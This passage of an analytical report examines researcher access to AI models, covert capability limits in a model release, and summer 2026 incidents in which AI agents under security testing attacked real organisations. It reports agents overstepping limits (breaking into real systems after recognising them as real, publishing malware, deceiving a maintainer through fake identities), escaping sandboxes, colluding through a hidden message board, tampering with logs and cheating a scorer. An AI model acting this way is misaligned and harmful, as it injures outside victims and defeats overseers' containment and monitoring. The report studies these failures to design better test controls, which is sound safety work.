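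These levels mainly measure the danger to the developer's secrets, which can differ greatly from the danger to the public. Charnock and colleagues count turning off classifiers or removing refusal training as black-box access, the shallowest level, because the evaluator still sees only the model's output. But an agent without those safeguards can do serious damage if it has open internet access, as AISI's July 2026 evaluation showed. Hurel and colleagues focus on what people might do with access and mention misbehaviour by the model only as a related problem. A developer that followed their matrix could protect its parameters well and still let an agent attack a stranger's server.

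Developers can give evaluators deeper access without handing over the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators study it through a controlled interface while the parameters stay on the developer's servers, or inviting them to work on site. Developers can also log what evaluators do and make their credentials expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues favour similar controls and recommend that evaluators request only the access they need for a particular test. These measures take staff time, which may be a bigger obstacle for some companies than the risk of theft.

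Time with the model matters too. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. An evaluator with three weeks or less usually has to rely on existing tests, because there isn't time to design new ones or repeat those that fail. Cutting four working weeks to one removes 15 days of testing, five times the length of a three-day safety review. Outside evaluators would probably find more flaws if developers gave them those 15 days than if the evaluators skipped their review. Developers have a reason to resist, since a long evaluation can delay a release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

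### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Researchers also need to know when a company is restricting the model they are using. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that, without warning users, weakened its answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Goldman reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. When users asked restricted questions about biology or cybersecurity, by contrast, Fable 5 visibly passed the request to a less powerful model.

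Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and argued that they would avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. Critics, including AI safety experts who usually agree with the company, objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of Fast AI argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while obstructing everyone else who tried to do the same. Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It promised to make the limits visible but did not promise to remove them.

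These limits applied to building AI systems, not to jailbreaking them, so they didn't directly forbid adversarial research. But hidden restrictions can ruin an evaluation. If a model gives a poor answer, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the ability or a safeguard has weakened its reply. She may underreport the model's abilities, which someone with an unrestricted version may later discover. When the restriction is visible, she at least knows the measurement failed and can ask for better access. The 0.03% figure isn't enough to judge how much this matters, because a small share of all traffic could still be a large share of one research group's work.

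### Would protection shelter bad actors?

Developers can reply that attackers would also claim to be researchers. In their summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Longpre and several co-authors concede that distinguishing legitimate researchers from malicious users is the difficult part of a technical safe harbour. In their paper, they also acknowledge that the counterarguments need more attention, and they call for empirical research on the trade-offs.

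The objection is weak against a promise not to sue. Under Longpre and colleagues' proposal, the promise protects only people who obey the law and the disclosure rules, and they may have to prove in court afterwards that they did. A criminal who used a jailbreak to write ransomware would not qualify. Someone might report a minor flaw as cover while keeping a serious one secret, but a developer that discovered this could still sue. The terms of service are also unlikely to stop someone who is already willing to commit a serious crime.

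Protecting researchers from account bans is harder to defend, because harm may happen before anyone investigates. The model's refusals and classifiers would still apply, but finding a jailbreak often takes many attempts, which a ban would interrupt. With this protection, someone who falsely claimed to be a researcher could keep trying.

The method of checking who is a researcher matters, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a developer flags 10,000 accounts for attempted jailbreaks, and 100 of them belong to genuine researchers. If it exempts anyone who claims to be doing research, and a tenth of the other users make that claim, it protects 990 impostors along with the 100 researchers. Suppose instead that it requires people to register their plans in advance and have a recognised institution confirm them. If 90 of the researchers do this, and one in a thousand of the other users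 deceives an institution, it protects 90 researchers and about 10 impostors.

Longpre and colleagues recommend roughly this kind of check. Researchers would register their names, affiliations, topics and timetable on a form, which the company would consult if it flagged their accounts. Another option in their paper is to let universities and non-profits approve researchers and take responsibility for misuse by anyone they approve. Either option would make it much harder for impostors to get protection.

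Both would also exclude some people who do useful work. In the example, ten genuine researchers get no protection, probably people without an institution, such as independent hackers or the artist whom Midjourney suspended. Registration also brings back some of the waiting that a safe harbour is meant to remove. An independent appeals process could help, but a researcher who wins after 30 days has still lost that time.

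Vetting doesn't prevent every leak. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues blame human error, technical error and poor protection. The case supports developers' reluctance to share their models' parameters, but it has little bearing on letting a researcher keep an ordinary account, which gives her no copy of the model to leak.

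How much developers should check researchers therefore depends on what they are offering. A promise not to sue over good-faith tests carries little risk, so it can cover almost everyone. Protection from bans justifies requiring registration, at least for research on weapons and serious cyberattacks, where one successful impostor could do great harm. Access to a model without safeguards calls for an individual agreement and a secure place to test it. The rules that Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 often failed to make these distinctions, so a person studying plagiarism could face the same penalties as a person seeking help with a weapon.

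## What went wrong in the security tests of summer 2026?

Irregular, a Tel Aviv startup, had agreements with its customers and a test environment that they all believed was closed to the internet. In some tests the environment was connected, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used the connection to break into the systems of real organisations.

Two more failures became public in the same few weeks. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access, and some targeted strangers. OpenAI's agents got out of an internal test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The three cases can only be compared loosely, because they weren't planned as an experiment and the tasks, models and number of runs differed. But a startup, a government institute and a large laboratory were testing similar models at about the same time, and each lacked a different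 kind of oversight.

### A fictional company with a real address

The evaluation that Irregular describes in most detail tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data in the company's database. Irregular simulated the company and its network. Its engineers invented a company name that they believed no real company or website used, but they had missed a little-known domain with that name. The model's instructions included the target's name and the internal addresses where it should look. The model stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, but it targeted the real domain in a handful.

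Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a machine to retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told its model, Claude, that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look. When Claude came across a real company, it therefore had some reason to treat the company as part of the exercise.

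Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name in four separate runs. It took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real, but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it then wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated.

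An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic finds it somewhat encouraging that the model that stopped was its newest, but notes that three accidents are not a controlled comparison.

The other developers have published much less.

| Developer | What its model did | When the developer knew | Public statement |
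|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | 23–24 July, from its own review | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Exploited a real website and used credentials to operate it | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Exploited a security flaw in another company's service | Late July, according to Irregular | By 6 August |
| Google | Got into the systems of three companies in May | Late July, according to Irregular | 18 September |

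OpenAI (2026) says that its model also attacked a real site that had the same name as the fictional target, and that Irregular has found no effects beyond that site's own data. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a source who said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had also changed the other company's internal systems. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Meta would publish a full retrospective.

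Google confirmed its case only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. In a statement carried in TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, Heather Adkins, who runs security engineering at Google, said the company had made sure the three organisations knew. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it had not told the public because its Gemini model had stopped by itself each time, so its safety checks had worked as intended. That is a generous reading, because Gemini stopped only after it had entered all three companies' systems.

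The developers reported eight intrusions in total, but there were probably fewer than eight victims. Irregular says that several customers' models attacked the domain with the matching name, so some of the reports must be about the same company.

### Why nobody noticed for three months

Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew of them until late July. The two victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to start searching its old tests for similar incidents two days later. It found signs of internet access the same day, stopped all its cyber evaluations, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular and the victims on 27 July.

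Irregular attributes the delay partly to its working conditions. Its staff usually have 48 to 72 hours to complete at least thousands of runs, typically on two or more models. The logs are enormous and full of attacks that the models are meant to carry out, and ordinary monitoring software flags most of this legitimate activity as suspicious. The real intrusions usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps.

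In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed the incidents on human error and time pressure, Bloomberg reported. He said that because of a misunderstanding, the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended". The fix was "very straightforward", and the company made it the same day.

Globes' August article in Hebrew, *המודלים השתוללו ואלופי הדיבייט מת"א תפסו כותרות ראשיות בעולם*, describes Irregular as a firm of about 50 people, then under a heavy workload. Without suitable monitoring tools, its staff spent days piecing together what had happened. Lawyers for all sides had to work out whether Irregular could legally share its transcripts with the developers.

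The complaint about logs is easy to believe. Irregular says that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations went wrong. Even at 1 in 10,000, 5,000 runs would contain an average of 0.5 real incidents. If a monitor wrongly flagged a hypothetical 1% of harmless runs, staff would have to review about 50 false alarms, or about 100 for every real incident.

But these tests were supposed to have no internet access, so staff didn't need to tell a simulated attack from a real one. They only needed to notice that a machine had connected to the internet. Experts told CNBC that monitoring could have detected the connection and allowed the testers to stop in time, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Anthropic looked for signs of internet access, which is a much narrower search than looking for bad behaviour, and this probably explains why it found the incidents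 so quickly.

The missing oversight was therefore containment and a check that it worked. Anthropic says that its models got out through "an open path", without defeating any barrier. Trying to reach an outside website from the test machine before the evaluation would have revealed the problem. Time pressure may explain why nobody did this, but the check would have taken very little time, even in a 48-hour job.

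Such a check helps only if both companies agree on what the setting should be. Irregular runs some tests with internet access on purpose, so an open connection doesn't look like a fault to someone who hasn't seen the agreement. Anthropic and Lahav both say there was a misunderstanding.

A more thorough search for matching names would not have prevented every incident. Only one of Anthropic's three incidents involved a matching name, and Google's model reached two of its three companies through login details it found in public. Irregular attributes all the incidents to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says each of its incidents arose in a different one. The two companies may mean different things by "scenario". If Anthropic is right, though, the fault lay in the environment the scenarios shared, and replacing one name would not have fixed it.

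Clearer instructions might have helped too. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope, but it hasn't reported testing this.

### How likely was an accident?

A rate below 1 in 10,000 sounds low, but evaluations have thousands of runs. If each run independently has a probability p of going wrong, the chance of at least one incident in n runs is

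1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents. The incident with the matching name occurred in four runs, so the three incidents involved six runs in total. The table compares the rates for one evaluation of 5,000 runs and for ten of that size.

| Rate | Chance per run | At least one in 5,000 runs | At least one in 50,000 runs |
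|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's ceiling | 1 in 10,000 | 39% | 99% |
| Anthropic, counting incidents | 1 in 47,000 | 10% | 65% |
| Anthropic, counting affected runs | 1 in 23,500 | 19% | 88% |

A company whose business is testing models should expect an accident before long, whichever of these figures is right. Irregular works for four of the largest developers and runs at least thousands of simulations before a release.

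None of the rates is exact. Irregular gives only an upper limit. Anthropic's total covers all the runs with possible internet access, including runs outside Irregular's environment, so the rate within the faulty environment was probably higher than the rate in the table.

The formula also assumes that accidents are spread evenly over the runs, but four of Anthropic's six affected runs had the same scenario, with the same unlucky name. Suppose one evaluation in ten has a faulty setup and the other nine carry no risk. If the average rate is still 1 in 10,000, the faulty evaluation will have about five incidents, so it will almost certainly have at least one. An evaluation picked at random then has about a 10% chance of an incident, compared with 39% if the risk were evenly spread.

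Accidents take less work to prevent when risk is uneven. If the danger comes from a faulty setup, one check before the evaluation starts can remove most of it, so nobody has to approve each of the 5,000 runs.

### The UK institute's deliberate access

AISI gave agents internet access in its July evaluation so that they could download tools for attacking a simulated network. It tested seven models. In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI counted a total of 19 separate actions against real people or organisations.

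In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created false identities and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence that any of the agents' actions caused real harm.

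AISI recorded incidents in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, which is more than 800 times Irregular's ceiling. At that rate, ten runs have a 57% chance of at least one incident. The AISI and Irregular figures don't measure quite the same thing, since AISI counted failed attempts and all its agents had internet access. Mythos 5 had incidents in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, while the five other models had none in 44 runs.

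The runs also affected each other. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Ten affected runs are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent accidents would be, but they show how one uncontained run can make a later one worse.

Without network limits or live monitoring, AISI depended on its general security software. That software raised an alert only because data was leaving through an anonymity network, a kind of traffic such software checks for. An agent that used only ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

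It's harder to say what would have been enough in AISI's case than in Irregular's. Testing the connection beforehand would only have confirmed that it worked as planned. Agents have good reasons to visit GitHub, the code-sharing site where most of the worst behaviour took place, because it hosts many security tools. AISI would have needed a control that let agents download from the site but not open accounts or write to people. This would have blocked most of the behaviour AISI describes, but it would also have made the tests somewhat less realistic, since human attackers do write to people.

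A more careful review of the task might also have helped. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. But AISI notes that the prompt doesn't explain every case, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still went beyond that scope.

The prompt had named several systems as off limits, according to OpenAI, but it didn't tell the agents how they could use the internet or forbid them to deceive people. AISI says that such instructions had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well, but that judgement was about older models. AISI could have checked in a regular review whether the judgement still held for Mythos 5, and this is probably the easiest precaution that AISI left out.

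### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI had cut its agents off from the internet while it tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out anyway, through previously unknown flaws in a software service that the test machines shared. The agents also used the service to leave each other messages, although they were supposed to be working separately. A commentary in the trade publication SC Media warns against conflating this case with Irregular's, because OpenAI's agents escaped, while Irregular's case came from a wrong setting.

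The damage was also greater. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected.

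Two outside organisations, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, studied the agents' messages and reasoning. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By then the agents could already produce an answer to any task. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept answers they had obtained by cheating. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to evade.

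OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July. Only OpenAI has given an account of what its staff knew before then, and that account reflects poorly on it.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how important this was |
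| 27 June | A security alert led to the message board | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity had brought down the shared service | Staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while the agents attacked Hugging Face | The tests continued |
| 19–20 July | Another alert, about unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and connected them to the attack |

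Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer.

OpenAI had software that reads agents' written reasoning and raises an alarm when it finds dangerous plans. The company used this software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That's plausible, but OpenAI improved the software after the attack, using what it learned about this behaviour, so the version that existed in early July might have done worse.

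More monitoring might not have helped without a rule about when to stop the evaluation. The June alert led staff to the message board, and they decided that the evaluation could go on, so someone might have dismissed another alert too. The agents had also put a lot of work into tampering with the logs of their own actions, so monitoring that relied on those logs could have missed some of what they did.

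Checking the containment in advance would have been enough at Irregular, but it was not enough at OpenAI. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, the isolated virtual computer in which the agents worked, but its staff couldn't test for flaws that nobody knew about. They closed some of the holes in early July, and by 8 July the agents had found new ones and rebuilt the message board. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

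Training was part of the cause. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test system had become more common over one training run, and that some had earned rewards. The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. A reviewer might have prevented much of the trouble without changing the network, by removing the apparently impossible tasks or giving agents an acceptable way to stop.

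The best time to intervene was probably the pause in early July, when the tests were already down and a proper review would have added little delay. If the people in charge had known what colleagues saw in May, they would have had good reason to keep the tests off until they understood why agents were communicating at all. Instead they treated the outage mainly as a fault in one service. OpenAI needed someone with all the information and the authority to refuse a restart, more than it needed another technical barrier.

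### Did the looser tests find more?

A defender of light oversight could argue that people learned things from these accidents that they would have missed in a safer test. The strongest support comes from AISI, which says it had never before seen deception and autonomy appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Mythos 5 would have had no maintainer to deceive on a sealed network with no people in it.

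But AISI made the discovery because the agent had internet access, not because nobody was monitoring it. Someone watching could have seen the agent create its first false identity and stopped the run before a stranger had to judge the code. Evidence of agents working together likewise sat on OpenAI's message board for weeks before anyone studied it properly. Closer oversight would have led to both findings sooner.

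Irregular doesn't think that the accidental break-in revealed anything notable about any model's abilities, because the real domain lacked common security measures and most of the leading models could easily have broken into it.

Poor oversight can also make a test's results misleading. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software. Most of the agents on the message board had got their answers by cheating, and OpenAI's scorer checked only whether an answer was correct. If nobody had looked at how the agents got their answers, OpenAI could have credited its models with solving tasks they had not solved.

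## Which controls on a test are worth the delay?

The accidents of summer 2026 had different causes, so no single precaution would have prevented them all. Testers need several controls, which take anywhere from minutes to weeks.

### What governments recommend

The broadest advice comes from three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published on 16 October 2026, contains ten voluntary practices, from preparing for an accident to reporting one. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies call these systems "super intelligence" agents, but don't define a minimum level of ability.

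The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. The guidance is for organisations that test models' cyber abilities, especially when an agent can run code or use a network, or when testers have reduced the model's safeguards. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published by the UK's AISI on 1 October, describes how the institute changed its tests after the July incident.

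None of the three is legally binding. iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, a report on other guidance from the agency, notes that ASD isn't a regulator and has no enforcement powers. AISI's changes apply only to AISI.

The advice may still gain some legal force. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the US practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, which would matter if a victim sued. Australia's government said on 10 November that it would require security controls and independent evaluation for companies that offer the most advanced models there. But the announcement came without a draft law or a start date, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman. It's also unclear whether the rules would cover a startup that only tests other companies' models.

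### Eight controls and what they cost

The delays in this table are rough estimates, because organisations seldom publish how long their controls take.

| Control | What it does | Likely delay | Loss of realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Staff work out how the agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network | Half a day to several days per type of test | None |
| Network allowlist | Blocks every internet address that staff haven't approved | A day or more, plus interruptions | Sometimes large |
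| Short-lived credentials | Passwords and access keys soon stop working | Hours, then almost nothing | Very small |
| Live monitoring | Software watches the agent and blocks actions or alerts staff | Weeks to build, then little per test | Small, unless it stops harmless runs |
| Tested shutdown | Staff rehearse stopping every run | About an hour | None |
| Recheck of target names | Staff confirm that no real organisation uses a fictional name | Minutes | None, unless the new name looks fake |
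| Retained records | Logs show what ran, and in which setup | Very little, but storage costs money | None |
| Senior sign-off | A named manager accepts the remaining risk | Hours to weeks | Large if the manager forbids realistic tests |

Threat modelling is worth doing early because it shows which of the other controls a test needs. Staff list what the agent can do and ask how else it could use each ability. If AISI had done this for GitHub before its July test, it might have noticed that an agent that could download tools from the site could also write to the people who maintain them. AISI now also checks that the agent can solve each task by the intended route, since it may try an unintended route if the task seems impossible.

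An allowlist limits the damage from mistakes that threat modelling misses. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend sending any remaining traffic through a monitored gateway, a single point where software can inspect it. If the agent needs a connection nobody foresaw, the test stops while staff decide whether to approve it. The approved connections can also have flaws. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI kept only a few connections, to services such as logging and authentication, and had agents attack those services. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of them.

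Short-lived credentials help when an agent steals a password or access key. OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets in July, and any that had expired would have been useless. Expiry doesn't stop an agent that uses a key immediately, so ASD also recommends making credentials easy to revoke.

Monitoring works best if it can block an action before it happens. Anthropic has built a classifier to detect attempts to probe aggressively or escape the test environment, as well as unexpected internet access. When it detects one of these, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes. That could still be too late, since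 the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published was public for only about an hour, and 15 systems ran it.

A monitor can also fail. The National Law Review summarises the US advice to keep agents away from the monitoring software and its logs, test the monitors by attacking them, and plant decoys that raise an alarm if an agent leaves its permitted area. Decoys take little effort to set up and rarely give false alarms, because an agent has no legitimate reason to touch them.

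An alarm helps little if staff don't know when they must act on it. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff found the agents' message board and let the evaluation continue. The US agencies recommend deciding in advance what counts as an incident or a near miss, how serious each kind is, and which events should stop a run automatically. Rehearsing the shutdown then shows whether staff can carry it out.

Rechecking a fictional company's name takes a few minutes, and it's worth doing shortly before the test because somebody may have registered the name since the last check. Testers can also use web addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which technical standards reserve so that nobody can register them. However, a model may recognise such an address as part of a test.

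Records let an organisation find out later what went wrong. Anthropic could search 141,006 old runs in July only because it still had the logs. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether an evaluator that discovers a faulty setup three months later could tell a customer which of its runs were affected. The evaluator would need to know which version ran, how staff had configured it, who approved it and what changed. Old logs may contain personal data or dangerous answers, so the organisation has to protect them and decide when to delete them.

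Senior sign-off is probably the easiest of these controls to do badly. A manager who approves every form adds delay but no safety, and one who doesn't know what the staff have seen may approve a dangerous restart, as happened at OpenAI in July. Sign-off helps most when the manager has to answer a specific question. AISI used to allow internet access by default in its cyber tests, but staff must now justify it each time.

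Instructions to the model add even less delay than these controls, and the US agencies recommend that the instructions state clearly what the agent may and may not do. But ASD warns against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* describes a scheme that scores each layer of a sandbox from 0, for no enforcement, to 4, for a limit that comes from the system's structure. A limit that the agent can ignore scores 1, and an instruction would presumably score no higher. The scheme is still under review, and the article is by the head of a software company, Coder, but the scores do distinguish limits that an agent can ignore from limits that are enforced.

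### What it costs to stop testing

Skipping a control can delay testing more than using it would, because a serious accident stops the tests. AISI ended the affected evaluation on 28 July and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. About nine weeks later, in the week of 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of its evaluation activity. Several AISI teams worked on the new controls with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI described this work as only the first phase.

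Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It soon restarted the internal ones, but external tests of unreleased models stayed paused for "several weeks", CNA reports. Anthropic announced on 31 August that they had resumed, so they were paused for 39 days at most. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security work as part of a wider security effort.

It's unclear which tests the two organisations postponed, or whether anyone missed a dangerous ability as a result. AISI might have been unable to test September's new models even if it had never paused. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The UK's AI minister confirmed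 that by October AISI was again evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

AISI's later results suggest what can remain unknown during a pause. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports tests on the institute's hardest simulated network, with the models' cyber safeguards off. Both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Astra models also found routes that AISI hadn't deliberately planted. The results came out almost three months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The pause may account for some of that time, though AISI also had to build the network.

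Attackers keep working while a test is paused. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, Nick Mo, who runs the security company Ridge Security Technology, says that criminals already use open-weight models with similar abilities and no refusals. He concludes that limiting access for legitimate customers makes security harder. His company has an interest in that access. His argument gives testers a reason to keep a halt short and narrow, but it doesn't justify continuing a test that is attacking strangers.

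OpenAI tried a narrower halt on 7 August, pausing only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security controls. Teams that met the controls could carry on, and the others had a reason to catch up. A company can do this only if it has written down its requirements and knows which teams meet them.

A rough calculation shows how much delay a precaution can justify. Suppose a check takes c working days and has a probability q of preventing an accident that would stop testing for P working days. On average it saves time if q is greater than c/P. AISI's nine weeks were about 45 working days, so:

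- a one-hour check pays for itself if it prevents one such accident in 360 evaluations
- a one-day check must prevent one in 45
- a one-week review must prevent one in nine

If a faulty setup gives an evaluation about a 10% chance of an incident, as in the earlier example based on Irregular's figures, then an hour spent checking the connection saves far more time on average than it takes. A full week's review saves almost as much time as it takes. This comparison leaves out the harm to victims, the main reason to prevent accidents, but it also assumes that every accident leads to a long halt.

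### Should agents have internet access during tests?

Dan Lahav of Irregular argues that testers can measure a model's abilities only under conditions close to the real threat. According to Insurance Journal, he and others have suggested that some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. A human attacker can download tools and read about a target, so an isolated test may underestimate a model that would do the same. Relaxing safeguards because of that low score could be dangerous.

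But the risk falls largely on people outside the test. Software companies have isolated their sandboxes for a generation to avoid collateral damage. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security company SentinelOne, warns that there may be victims nobody knows about. This is plausible, because two of the organisations Claude broke into hadn't noticed. The owner of an attacked website can't refuse to take part and may gain nothing from the result. Testers who benefit while strangers bear the risk will tend to accept more risk than those strangers would.

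Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, thinks it's too late to keep models offline because companies are already testing them on the internet, deliberately or not. That's a weak reason to connect more tests, because past accidents don't make the next one less harmful.

An isolated test is also more likely to mislead when the agent fails, because internet access might have helped it succeed. If the agent breaks into a realistic target offline, testers already know it has the ability. On AISI's network, for example, more access couldn't have raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate, since it succeeded in every run, but it might have changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which always failed. Testers can therefore start offline and consider adding internet access only when a failure leaves an important question open.

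An agent may need only part of what the internet offers. If it needs software, testers can put copies on a local server. If it needs information, they can store web pages in advance. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web material that OpenAI has built. OpenAI restarted its paused training on 1 October without live internet access, which it says is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". Stored pages go out of date, and an agent can't use them to practise attacking a live service.

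Testers can build imitations of sites that an agent has to use as well as read. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* explains how the company tests the agent in its Chrome browser on thousands of simulated websites. A person describes the tasks, and other agents design the sites, build them and look for faults. The test agent visits what appear to be the normal addresses, but the sandbox sends its requests to the imitations. Google made the imitations this realistic because agents noticed when an address looked artificial or a site seemed half-finished. An agent that suspects a test may behave differently than in real use.

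Google's method also makes results easier to compare, since every run starts from the same state while real websites keep changing. But Google mainly wanted to know whether an agent could complete ordinary tasks and resist hidden instructions, so its results don't show that an imitation web would be realistic enough for testing attacks on companies. A startup also may not be able to afford one.

People are the hardest part of the internet to imitate. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real software maintainer. Testers could instead pay people to play the maintainer and warn them beforehand that an agent might lie to them. They would be more suspicious than an unprepared stranger, so the test would be somewhat less realistic, but everyone involved would have agreed to take part.

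A test run offline still needs containment. OpenAI's red-teaming agents found vulnerabilities that let them escape the virtual machines meant to isolate them, and a hidden way to communicate with each other. OpenAI says it has disclosed and fixed vulnerabilities in several isolation products, but a more capable agent may find others.

### Three tests that need different controls

AISI already has a method for matching controls to risk, described in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. The toolkit includes free software for isolating agents and a protocol that classifies isolation by which tools the model can use, how well the sandbox protects the computer it runs on, and what the agent can reach over the network. Senior staff and technical leads choose the protections for each evaluation. A test can need strict limits in one of these areas and hardly any in another.

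Consider a team that runs three kinds of test. In one, a tester types requests into a released chatbot that has no tools. In another, an agent writes and runs code on a machine with no internet connection. In the last, an agent with its safeguards off attacks a simulated network and has some internet access. The team could assign its controls like this:

| Control | Text-only chatbot | Agent offline | Agent online, safeguards off |
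|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Short note for the whole project | Once per type of task | Before each evaluation |
| Network | No extra limits | No connection, checked before each evaluation | Allowlist and gateway; no posting or messaging |
| Credentials | Tester's own account | Fake ones only | Real ones expire within hours |
| Monitoring | None | Alarm on any outside connection | Software that blocks actions, with a person on duty |
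| Shutdown | None | Tested once per setup | Rehearsed before each evaluation |
| Target names | Not applicable | Checked once per setup | Checked on the day |
| Records | Requests and answers | Setup and full logs | Setup and full logs, stored where the agent can't change them |
| Sign-off | A colleague, once per project | Technical lead, once per setup | Senior manager, each evaluation |

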